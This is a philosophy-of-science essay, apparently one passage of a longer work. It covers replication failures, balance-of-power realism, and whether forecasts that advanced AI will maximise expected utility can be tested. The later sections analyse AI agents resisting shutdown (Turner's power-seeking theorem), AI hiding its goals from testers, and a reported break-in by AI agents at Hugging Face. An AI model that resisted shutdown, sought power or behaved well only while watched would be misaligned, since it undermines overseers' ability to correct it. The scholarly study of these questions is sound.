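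The details of an experiment still matter. In 2020 Justin Landy and colleagues had up to fifteen teams independently design studies to answer the same five questions. For four of the five, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. Moderators clearly exist, but Many Labs 5 counts against the narrower claim that experts can usually identify the one that made a replication fail.

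Replicators also have flexibility in design and analysis. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) shows that common forms of this flexibility make it easy to publish a false failure to replicate that looks rigorous. Ebersole and colleagues reduced this risk by registering their plans in advance and letting the original authors criticise them. A replication deserves more suspicion when the replicator alone chose the design and analysis.

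### Constraints on generality

In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed a remedy similar to Walker and Cohen's. They wanted every empirical paper to include a "constraints on generality" statement, in which the authors say for which people, materials, procedures and periods they expect the result to hold, and why. The authors would also say if they know of no other limits.

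Researchers who run a memory experiment on Dutch students might write that they expect the same result from any adult who reads Dutch fluently, but only with everyday words. If someone then repeated the experiment with retired nurses in Utrecht and didn't get that result, the researchers couldn't reply that nurses are different, though they could fairly set aside a failure with obscure legal terms. Researchers who want attention have an incentive to claim as much as possible, but if they state no limits, they should accept failures with almost any adults or words as evidence against their claim.

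There is little evidence on how authors use these statements. Beth Clarke, Sarah Schiavone and Simine Vazire studied the limitations reported in 440 articles published between 2010 and 2020 in one journal of social and personality psychology. They estimated that 52% mentioned a threat to external validity, which mostly concerns whether a result holds for other people and settings. But a limitation such as "our participants were students" is much weaker than the statement Simons and colleagues asked for, because it leaves open whether the authors expect other people to behave differently.

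It is also unclear how well authors can foresee the limits of their own findings. Many Labs 5 was a fairly good test of this, because it corrected replication designs that the original authors had objected to. The corrections made little difference to the results. A wrong constraint can still be useful, because other researchers can show that it is wrong.

### Is a failed replication a refutation?

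Rubin (2025), in *The replication crisis is less of a “crisis” in Lakatos’ philosophy*, argues that failed replications are more worrying for a follower of Popper than for a follower of Lakatos. On Rubin's reading, Popper treats scientific theories as universal statements such as "all swans are white", which a black swan contradicts. Lakatos thought a scientific theory should claim a causal connection, such as "swanness causes whiteness". A black swan doesn't contradict this claim, because some other cause may have interfered.

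Rubin concludes that a failed replication can refute a theory on Popper's view, but can refute only a prediction on Lakatos's. Lakatosians can then look for a hidden moderator without giving up the theory's hard core. Rubin's example is "swanness causes whiteness, apart from in Australia, where swanness causes blackness". He also rejects Rolf Zwaan and colleagues' suggestion that replications help to separate progressive programmes from degenerating ones, because in his view only successful new predictions can do that.

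But those predictions have to succeed, so Lakatosians can't defend a programme indefinitely by inventing new moderators. Someone who blames a hidden moderator implies that the effect will return once the missing feature is restored, and in Many Labs 5 it mostly didn't. Rubin accepts that if such auxiliary hypotheses fail, we should be less confident that the programme is progressing. If these failures are common across a field, Lakatosians probably have almost as much reason to worry as Popperians.

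Failed replications can also take away successes already credited to a programme. If Galle's new planet had turned out to be a flaw in his telescope, Newton's programme would have lost one of its most famous confirmations. Likewise, if a striking result in psychology doesn't replicate, the prediction behind it may never have come true. Lakatos judged programmes mostly by a few dramatic successes, so he had at least as much reason as Popper to want them checked.

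Rubin may also overstate the problem for Popperians. Most psychological theories concern averages, so a single null result may be due to chance, and Popper did not think a result that nobody can repeat refutes a theory.

### Realism and the balance of power

Political scientists can't repeat historical events in a laboratory, so disputes about scope last longer in their field. One such dispute concerns realism, a family of theories which hold that states compete for power or security because no authority stands above them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that this competition makes states balance, meaning that when one becomes too strong, others arm themselves or form alliances against it.

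The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that European states had often hidden from a threat or joined the stronger side instead of balancing. Stephen Walt, Randall Schweller, and Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder had meanwhile proposed more specific accounts of when states balance.

| Account | When do states balance? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz, 1979 | Balances tend to form whenever several states want to survive and no authority stands above them | One state dominating for a long time without serious opposition |
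| Walt, 1987 | Against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest | States regularly joining whichever state threatens them most |
| Christensen and Snyder, 1990 | Among several great powers, states rush to help their allies if they think attack is easier than defence, and leave the fighting to others if they think defence is easier | States standing aside although they thought attack was easier |
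| Schweller, 1994 | When they are threatened and content with what they have; states that want more tend to join the side that seems to be winning | Contented states regularly joining a side that threatens them |

In 1997 John Vasquez argued in the *American Political Science Review* that these revisions were degenerating in Lakatos's sense. He said that realists kept reformulating the theory to deal with contrary evidence, and that the new versions predicted few new facts. He also complained that realists would not say which version had to fail before they gave up the paradigm. A state that balances supports Waltz, but Schweller can explain one that joins the stronger side, and Christensen and Snyder can explain one that stands aside.

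The journal printed replies from all of them. Waltz answered that Vasquez had confused a theory with its applications. He said his theory explained why balances keep forming and was never meant to predict what a particular state would do. In his view, Walt had described how statesmen choose their allies and had not produced a new theory.

Waltz had written in 1979 that his theory was not one of foreign policy, so he did not invent this limit to escape Vasquez. But the limit leaves the theory hard to test. In 2000, when no alliance had formed against the United States since the end of the Cold War, Waltz wrote that the balance would one day be restored but that the theory could not predict when. Because this prediction has no date, no period of American dominance, however long, strictly contradicts it.

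Walt had a better reply. He argued that states balance against threats, which depend on distance, offensive weapons and aggressive intentions as well as overall power. This explains why most of the strongest industrial countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, although it was more powerful than the Soviet Union. It also explains cases in which states did balance against the strongest power, so it keeps the earlier theory's successes and accounts for some of its exceptions, as Lakatos required. Vasquez thought that the evidence for Walt's version was evidence against Waltz's, and that the theories' similar names hid this. He seems right about the evidence, but a theory that replaces a mistaken one can be progress even if its author doesn't call the earlier one mistaken.

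Schweller called his work a refinement. Waltz had assumed that states want security above all, and Schweller considered states that want more than they have, such as Mussolini's Italy, which joined the war on Germany's side in June 1940 as France was collapsing. Christensen and Snyder said that their account filled a gap. Waltz had warned that when there are several great powers, states may be dragged into an ally's war, as in 1914, or leave others to stop an aggressor, as in the 1930s, but he hadn't said when to expect each. Christensen and Snyder started from those two cases, but Christensen later applied a revised version to European alliances from 1865 to 1940.

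Vasquez's criticism is more convincing against realism as a whole than against the individual revisions. Each revision rules something out if scholars can establish its condition without looking at which side a state chose. They can do this for distance and weapons, and they can look for beliefs about attack and defence in war plans written before the crisis. Aggressive intentions and greed are more doubtful, because scholars may be tempted to infer that Italy was greedy because it joined Germany. Realism in general can't be defended by choosing whichever revision fits each case, just as the reviewers of the Spanish replication couldn't count all their suggestions as one explanation.

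Jack Levy and William Thompson tested another restriction in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010). They argued that states form coalitions against a dominant land power, which can invade them, but not usually against a dominant sea power, which is more interested in markets than in their territory. The absence of an alliance against the United States would then not be an anomaly. The restriction also applied to earlier centuries, so they checked it against great-power alliances over the previous five hundred years. Coalitions against the leading power were common on the European continent and much rarer in the global system, where the leading powers were maritime. The test was not blind, because Levy and Thompson already knew that European states had repeatedly united against Napoleon but not against the Royal Navy.

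## Does the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility rule anything out?

Waltz's undated forecast of a new balance of power rules out very little, and critics say that a well-known forecast about artificial intelligence rules out nothing. It predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers, agents that always choose the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Some people worry that such an agent could do enormous harm if its values were slightly wrong.

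Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates the calculation with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 for heads and costs £4 for tails. Its expected value in money is ½ × £10 − ½ × £4 = £3. Expected utility theory replaces the amounts of money with utilities, which are numbers representing how much the agent wants each outcome, and the known chances with the agent's degrees of belief.

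### How to lose 99p on one apple

The usual argument for the forecast is the coherence argument. Bales credits Steve Omohundro with first sketching it in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, with developing it.

Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, and will pay 1p for any swap it prefers. It starts with an apple and £1.

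| Trade | The agent now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | An apple | 100p |
| Apple for banana | A banana | 99p |
| Banana for carrot | A carrot | 98p |
| Carrot for apple | An apple | 97p |

After 33 rounds the agent has 1p and the apple it started with. It has paid 99p to end up with the same apple, and it agreed to every trade. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. An agent that gave each item a number and always chose the higher one could not be caught this way, because if the first number is higher than the second and the second is higher than the third, the third cannot be higher than the first.

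John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse |
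| Independence | An agent that prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the alternative prize is the same |

The coherence argument adds that someone can lead an agent that violates any of these conditions into a guaranteed loss, and that highly capable agents will not let this happen. It follows that they will act as if they maximised expected utility. "As if" means that a system need not contain a utility function or calculate anything with one.

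### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that every possible agent maximises expected utility. We can give any system a utility function that assigns 1 whenever it does what it would in fact do in those circumstances, and 0 whenever it does anything else. Over 100 steps the system scores 100, and one that behaves differently scores less. Even a robot with its motors wired to a random number generator therefore maximises utility, under a function that values exactly the movements it makes.

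The construction needs a small correction if the system can affect how long it runs. Suppose a twitching robot will break down after 10 steps, but would last for 100 if it spent one step oiling itself. It scores 10 if it twitches until it breaks and would score 99 if it stopped for oil, so the robot that never stops is not maximising this function. We can fix this by giving the robot no more points once it first departs from its usual behaviour, so that stopping for oil scores less than 10.

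Bales points out that we can defend the agent with the apple in a similar way, by giving it a higher utility for a banana after the first trade than for an apple after the first trade, and so on round the circle. On this description, the agent got what it wanted for its 3p. Such a description is not always silly. In an example from the research group AI Impacts, someone who pays for a round trip to Paris ends up at home with less money but has not been money-pumped.

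The claim "this system maximises some utility function" therefore has no potential falsifiers, just like "it will rain tomorrow or it won't". AI Impacts' summary of the debate, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

The theorem itself does rule out some preferences once we fix the list of outcomes. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it", she can't be maximising expected utility, because the value of the coin toss is an average of the two and an average can't be higher than both. If we add "Benjamin gets it after a fair toss" to the list, her preference can be consistent with maximising expected utility.

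### What a shopper's choices can reveal

Economists faced this difficulty long before it arose for AI. They held that people buy what they like best among the things they can afford, but someone could explain any purchase by saying that the buyer must have liked it best. In 1938 Paul Samuelson showed that purchases can contradict the theory if we assume that tastes stay the same between them.

On Monday bread costs £1 a loaf and milk £2 a bottle, and a shopper spends £10 on five bottles of milk. On Tuesday bread costs £2 and milk £1, and the same shopper spends £10 on five loaves. On Monday five loaves would have cost only £5, leaving enough for two bottles of milk as well. Assuming that people prefer more to less, the shopper therefore preferred five bottles of milk to five loaves. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase shows the opposite preference, so no fixed ranking of baskets of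 bread and milk fits both days.

A defender can say that the shopper's tastes changed overnight. This in effect treats Monday's bread and Tuesday's bread as different goods, so no pair of purchases on different days can contradict the theory. The shopper's tastes may have changed, perhaps because drinking five bottles of milk made them ill. But we would then expect them to avoid milk on Wednesday at Monday's prices, and we could check whether they do.

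We can calculate how much the theory rules out when tastes are fixed. A shopper who divided the £10 at random each day would contradict it only if each day's basket was affordable on the other day. Each basket has a one in three chance of this, so the two purchases would contradict the theory one time in nine. More purchases at other prices would make the test stricter. If tastes may change daily, the chance of a contradiction is zero however many purchases we observe.

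### Outcomes, simplicity and long plans

Defenders of the coherence argument often accept Shah's construction. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. For the forecast to rule anything out, its defenders have to limit which utility functions they allow, as economists did when they fixed the shopper's tastes.

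| Proposed limit | What it rules out | Why might advanced AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent values only outcomes | Paying to go round in a circle; refusing to lie when a lie would bring a better result | Developers reward systems for results |
| The utility function is simple | Behaviour that one can describe only by listing it step by step | Simple functions are easier to compute, and training may favour them |
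| The agent plans over long periods | Twitching until the robot breaks, when a pause for oil would allow more twitches | Customers want agents that can finish long tasks |

Defenders can treat each limit as a prediction or as a scope condition. If they predict that advanced AI will have values of this kind, a system with other values would be a counterexample. If they make the limit a scope condition, the forecast does not apply to such a system. Musgrave's economists could switch between two such readings of "assume a balanced budget" without changing the wording.

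Valuing only outcomes is the most important limit and the hardest to define. If an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one moment, the limit leaves out much of what people care about, including whether anyone was murdered along the way. If an outcome can be a whole history, Shah's construction works again. A middle course would let the agent care about many future moments but not about its own actions as such. That would still exclude the many people who won't lie even when they are sure that lying would help them and nobody would find out.

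In a 2026 reply to Shah's objection, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect AI to meet this limit. He argued that developers train AI systems by grading their results, so training eliminates strategies that run in circles, whatever preferences over histories one could invent to justify them. He cited the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents that July. He thought agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

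This is a good argument for expecting systems that are effective at getting results. But it rests on a prediction about how companies will train AI, which no theorem about preferences implies. It also doesn't show that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had a complete and consistent ranking of everything, because a break-in can succeed without one.

If the theory is limited to simple utility functions, it rules out a great deal. A system that makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions could behave in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less. If each described function has a single best course of behaviour, fewer than one behaviour in 2⁸⁹⁹ maximises a function that simple. We have to exclude ties because a function that values everything equally is extremely simple, and any behaviour maximises it. Some of the remaining simple functions are also useless to the argument,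 such as one that rewards twitching every time or one that rewards behaving like a rock.

The limit on planning helps us predict what the twitching robot will do. If its utility depends on the total number of twitches, it will stop for oil when it plans 100 steps ahead, but never when it plans only one step ahead.

At least some of these limits predate Shah's objection. The money pump had always assumed that one apple is as good as another, no matter when the agent gets it, and Yudkowsky had said that logic alone doesn't prove this. Turning that assumption into a condition is more like what happened to Cauchy's lemma about stretching the rubber than like adding "except on mountains". But Shah was right that most of the argument depends on these limits. He later added that in a perfectly predictable world the theorem would require little more than transitivity. If AI is also dangerous in that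 world, transitivity can hardly be the reason.

### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

Bales also finds problems in earlier steps of the argument, before Shah's objection arises. He reports that nobody has produced a true money pump for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay the same penny to avoid a terrible outcome whether the risk is 10%, 1% or one in a billion. That may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss. Bales suggests that one could drop continuity or treat it as a simplifying assumption.

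He has stronger doubts about whether capable systems will avoid exploitation. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Somebody could in principle take money from the board by leading it around this cycle of trades, but this rarely seems to matter in practice, since the exploiter would have to know the board's preferences and be able to offer the right trades. It is usually easier to defraud a company in some other way, and consistent preferences don't protect against that.

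Exact maximisation also takes an impractical amount of computing for a system with a detailed picture of the world. Developers could also put the effort that consistency requires into making the system better at something else. In 2018 Shah had already written that an agent might leave a flaw alone if repairing it was not worth the trouble.

Bales settles on the weaker forecast that the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI towards behaving like an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations it often meets. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had also argued against Shah that such a pressure exists. The weaker forecast is more believable than the original, but a pressure of unknown strength is compatible with almost any amount of inconsistency. The forecast becomes testable if someone predicts, for example, that inconsistencies will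 become rarer as systems become more capable, and that those which harm a system most will disappear first.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged a different condition, that an agent's preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo without being indifferent. An indifferent agent would choose Rome if offered an extra £1 to go there, but an agent that can't compare the two holidays wouldn't choose Rome because of a pound.

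Such an agent could be exploited if it accepted every trade it had no objection to. Say it starts with a ticket to Rome and £1, and has no objection to swapping them for a ticket to Oslo. It also has no objection to swapping Oslo for Rome without the £1. Making both swaps would leave it £1 poorer for certain. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down Rome with £1, it refuses Rome without it, so it avoids the loss even though its preferences are still incomplete.

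Thornley concluded that there are no coherence theorems, in the sense of theorems showing that every agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser risks choosing something worse than it could have had. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent can be represented this way if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, and does not involve losses.

Bales disagrees in a note. He suspects, without developing the point, that an exploitability argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model how AI will behave. Someone who watched the agent choose Oslo and then refuse Rome might well say that it preferred Oslo. But if we repeated the experiment many times and it sometimes chose Rome, with or without the £1, that description would no longer fit.

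A defender has a better reply if the agent can plan ahead. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent either a ticket to Rome, with an offer to swap it for Oslo plus £1, or a ticket to Oslo, with an offer to swap it for Rome plus £1. If the agent keeps its ticket whenever it lacks a preference, it has an even chance of each city. If it always swaps, it has the same even chance and £1 more. It therefore has a reason to commit to swapping, and will then act as if the two cities were equally good. But it has this reason only where it expects such offers, so it may still lack preferences elsewhere. Those cases matter in practice to Thornley, who hopes to train AI systems that lack a preference about when people switch them off.

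### Ngo's demand for predictions

In one of a series of online conversations in late 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued about whether Yudkowsky's confidence in expected utility theory was justified. Ngo asked whether the theory's successes in economics were important evidence. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was a better example. He argued that humans had reached the Moon even though evolution had shaped them for life on the savanna, which showed how widely the underlying pattern generalises.

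Ngo replied that he wanted successful predictions. Yudkowsky thought this unreasonable, because the theory's basic predictions are so familiar that nobody gives it credit for them. His examples were that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and use both in deciding how to act, and that someone stopped by a regulation from making money in one way will look for another. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex and gets no credit because everyone already knew that.

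Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is some evidence for a theory, but said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already have. He expected a deep theory to have produced surprising results too, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He said he would have loved detailed advance predictions, but that people often have to act without them.

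Yudkowsky was right that known facts can support a theory. Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory because Newton's gave a different figure for it. But almost any theory on which people have desires and beliefs implies that they will look for ways round a regulation, so this behaviour doesn't favour expected utility theory over the others. Expected utility theory is distinctive in multiplying probabilities by utilities on one consistent scale, and the evidence from humans counts against that part. Bales notes that humans violate the theory's conditions in various ways, while many other animals at least roughly satisfy them. A defender who replies that humans are only approximately coherent has to say how close an approximation the theory predicts.

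A participant in the later discussion made a real advance prediction about bacteria. Bacteria turn some chemicals into others and back again, and a cell that ran both reactions at once would waste energy, much like the agent with the apple. The participant therefore predicted that one should be able to assign values to a cell's chemicals so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose products are worth less than its ingredients. The participant knew of no results either way. People could also be tempted to redescribe failures of this prediction, since biologists have proposed that some animals run such wasteful cycles to keep warm. In that case, at least, one can check whether the cycles speed up in the cold.

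### Theorems with their conditions attached

Alexander Turner, Shah and colleagues took a more explicit approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states, always knows its current state, and collects a reward that depends on that state. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

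In a small example, a machine can either let people switch it off, which puts it in state A for good, or stay on and settle permanently in state B, C or D. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and A gets the highest reward in 6 of them. A machine that maximises its long-run reward will therefore stay on in the other 18.

This result still allows that any particular machine may accept being switched off, because its reward function may be one of the 6. But the result is much easier to criticise than the original forecast, since one can ask whether real systems meet each condition.

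The 24 cases count equally in the theorem, but developers don't choose rewards at random. If they deliberately give A the highest reward, what happens in the majority of cases is irrelevant. The theorem also assumes that the machine behaves optimally, which no large trained system does. Turner later warned against drawing conclusions about trained systems from what would be optimal, partly because a system doesn't necessarily try to obtain the reward used to train it. In 2022, he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many decision procedures that are not optimal, provided that one can suitably redirect them towards different goals.

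The result also depends on attaching rewards to states. If rewards instead attach to sequences of button presses, and the machine can still press three dead buttons after people switch it off, each first choice leads to three possible sequences. The best sequence is then as likely to begin with being switched off as with staying on, so the tendency to stay on disappears. This happens for the same reason that Shah could find a utility function for a twitching robot.

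In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thought the claim might predict little, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thought it was more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

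## What do measurements of AI models say about coherent goals?

Researchers can also test the forecast more directly by giving existing AI models the same task many times and checking how consistent they are. One group did this and concluded that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Another group asked models to choose between outcomes and concluded that they have coherent values. People on each side of the dispute soon found reasons to discount the result that favoured the other side.

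### The same mistake every time, or a different one

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the errors of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. A system with no stable goal, the "hot mess" of the title, should go wrong in different ways. Statisticians separate the two by comparing a system's answers with their own average. Bias is the distance from that average to the right answer, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around the average. The mean squared error is then

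error = bias² + variance

Suppose we ask four models, four times each, at what temperature water boils at 7,500 feet. The right answer is about 92 °C.

| Model | Answers (°C) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 0% |
| B | 84, 100, 84, 100 | 92 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
| C | 94, 102, 94, 102 | 98 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 31% |
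| D | 91, 95, 91, 95 | 93 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". It describes the mix of errors and not their size. Model D is by far the most accurate of the four, yet it scores 80%, because most of the little error it makes is scatter. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.)

The research, done in summer 2025, covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters). The models answered questions about science, general knowledge and topics such as self-preservation, and fixed bugs in real software. Each model usually made at least 30 attempts at each question.

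On every kind of task, errors were more scattered when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate throughout, and their errors on easy general-knowledge questions were less scattered. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

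Hägele and colleagues illustrate the kind of accident they expect with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They add that an AI could still coherently pursue a bad goal if its developers trained it to.

One of the authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed a "hot mess theory" in 2023, according to which more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He asked five scientists he knew to rank 60 AI models, organisms, people and organisations by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. He called this a pilot study, and the scientists' rankings of coherence differed widely. He also suggested that people may find a clever animal's behaviour incoherent only because they don't understand what it is trying to do.

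Sohl-Dickstein said in advance that he would worry if intelligence and coherence started to rise together. In the 2026 experiments, larger models were more consistent on the easy questions. His theory was that intelligence makes behaviour less coherent, but Hägele and colleagues accordingly make the weaker claim that larger models are not reliably more coherent in their errors. Supporters of the hot mess theory have therefore narrowed it too, although they published the results that made this necessary.

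### Is scatter a sign of having no goals?

Critics objected that this kind of incoherence has little to do with lacking goals. One imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error comes from variance, so it scores as highly incoherent even though it makes hardly any errors. That score is no reason to think it can't pursue a goal. By contrast, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent.

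This is a flaw in the experiments as a test of the optimiser account. A model may get a chemistry question wrong because it lacks the ability to answer it. To find out which goal a system is pursuing, researchers need a task in which it is able to pursue either of two goals. In one well-known case, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right. The error was consistent, and lack of ability doesn't explain it.

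But the same critic expected both bias and variance to fall as models improve, and had no firm view on which would fall faster. The critic thought either outcome would be compatible with an AI that behaves well during tests to hide its intentions. If so, no value of error-incoherence could have counted for or against the optimiser account, so its supporters could not have claimed a success if the errors had turned out to be mostly bias. An AI could hide its goals from testers, but one would want evidence from occasions when it didn't know anyone was watching, as with the parapsychologist whose powers fade in front of sceptics.

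Another participant in the debate found a version of the account that does make a prediction. Some people expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than the goals its developers intended. If they are right, its failures in those situations should be competent and consistent, which means mostly bias. The results are only weak evidence against this version, because most of the tasks gave the models no second goal to pursue.

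Some supporters had answered the 2023 essay by multiplying intelligence by coherence and calling the product "competence". If we replace "intelligent" with "competent" in the usual arguments about AI risk, an incoherent AI is not a counterexample, because it isn't competent. Taken alone, this is like defining a polyhedron as any figure that satisfies Euler's formula. But the person who proposed it added that companies select for competence, since a system that can't stick to a task will do badly in the market. That prediction about what companies will build could turn out to be false, and nobody invented it to deal with the 2026 results.

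Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They originally called their measure simply "incoherence", and they now say it is separate from how often a model fails and from how self-consistent its successful work is. This narrows their claim openly and leaves it testable. Their abstract still moves rather quickly from the mix of errors in 2025 models to the accidents that future AI will cause.

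### Larger models and longer reasoning

Critics also said that error-incoherence fell or stayed level in most comparisons between smaller and larger models, and that Hägele and colleagues had emphasised the exceptions. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions as size increased, and rose slightly on the hardest group. One of the authors replied that it had clearly risen in two of the three settings they highlighted. But those two were the survey of people's opinions and the small models trained to imitate an optimiser. The authors now describe the relationship between size and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which seems right.

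Hägele and colleagues also argued that optimisers are extremely rare among systems that change step by step, so we shouldn't expect AI to become one without considerable effort. Critics replied that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and developers have built those by training for them. Both objections concern what follows from the data, and anyone can check them, so neither makes the optimiser account untestable.

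Hard questions might explain the link between long reasoning and scattered errors by causing both. To rule this out, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer half gave more scattered answers than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

A critic suggested that the questions themselves might still be responsible. Suppose a short argument can make only answer A look right, while a long one can make A, B or C look right. Short attempts will then agree with one another and long ones won't, whichever model is answering. If this is the explanation, different models should show much the same pattern on the same questions. Qwen3 models of every size gave nearly identical results on the science questions, but the pattern varied more between different companies' models.

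Deliberately changing the amount of reasoning is more informative. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. So although models tend to give more scattered answers when they happen to reason for a long time, encouraging them to reason for longer doesn't generally increase the scatter, which favours the critics on this point.

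Averaging several attempts also reduces scatter. Averaging n answers from o4-mini divided the variance by roughly n. Averaging 16 independent answers from model C in the table would cut its variance from 16 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 31% to under 3%, while its bias stayed the same. A developer could therefore make such a system much more consistent without retraining it. This works for answering questions, but an AI that acts in the world often can't undo its first attempt.

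### Do models' choices fit a utility function?

The evidence on the other side comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, which of two outcomes they preferred. The model had to reply "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, because models often give different answers to the same question.

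They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and each has a variance of ½, the AI should choose x about 84% of the time.

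The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the apple, the banana and the carrot. Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When they could answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

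The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* presented this as a challenge to the view that language models are passive tools without values of their own. The experiment was a more demanding test than Shah's example of the twitching robot, which maximises some utility function whatever it does. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes beforehand, so the models' choices could have failed to fit a utility function.

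This conflicts less directly with the Hot Mess results than it seems to. Mazeika and colleagues estimated a model's average preference from repeated answers, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much individual answers depart from the average. An AI that chooses x over y 84% of the time has a clear average preference, but about one answer in six goes against it.

### Rewording the question

In their most widely discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A critic repeated the experiment and then changed the wording. One original question was whether the model preferred that 600 Christians or 500 Muslims survive a terminal illness. The critic's version added that the other group would die.

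| GPT-4o's implied exchange rate | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

One of the authors replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities need not be the same. This resembles the claim that Monday's bread and Tuesday's bread are different goods, which made a shopper's purchases compatible with any theory. The reply is fairer than that claim, because the original question left the fate of the other group open. But then the original answers don't show that GPT-4o would trade lives, because only the new wording describes a trade. The author agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that the exchange rates came much closer to equality when models could reason before answering.

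The critic's result also partly supports Mazeika and colleagues. GPT-4o ranked Nigerian lives highest and American lives lowest under both wordings, with Japanese lives in between. The rewording changed the size of the preferences but not their order, so the phrasing of one question can't explain the whole pattern.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also points out that the original questions had no neutral option. In a new test on the same countries, models showed a clear hierarchy when they had to take a side, which the paper treats as a sign that forced choices can create apparent preferences. The worry is reasonable, but people who would tick "no preference" can also lean consistently one way when pressed. A neutral option is a better measure of how strong a preference is than of whether one exists.

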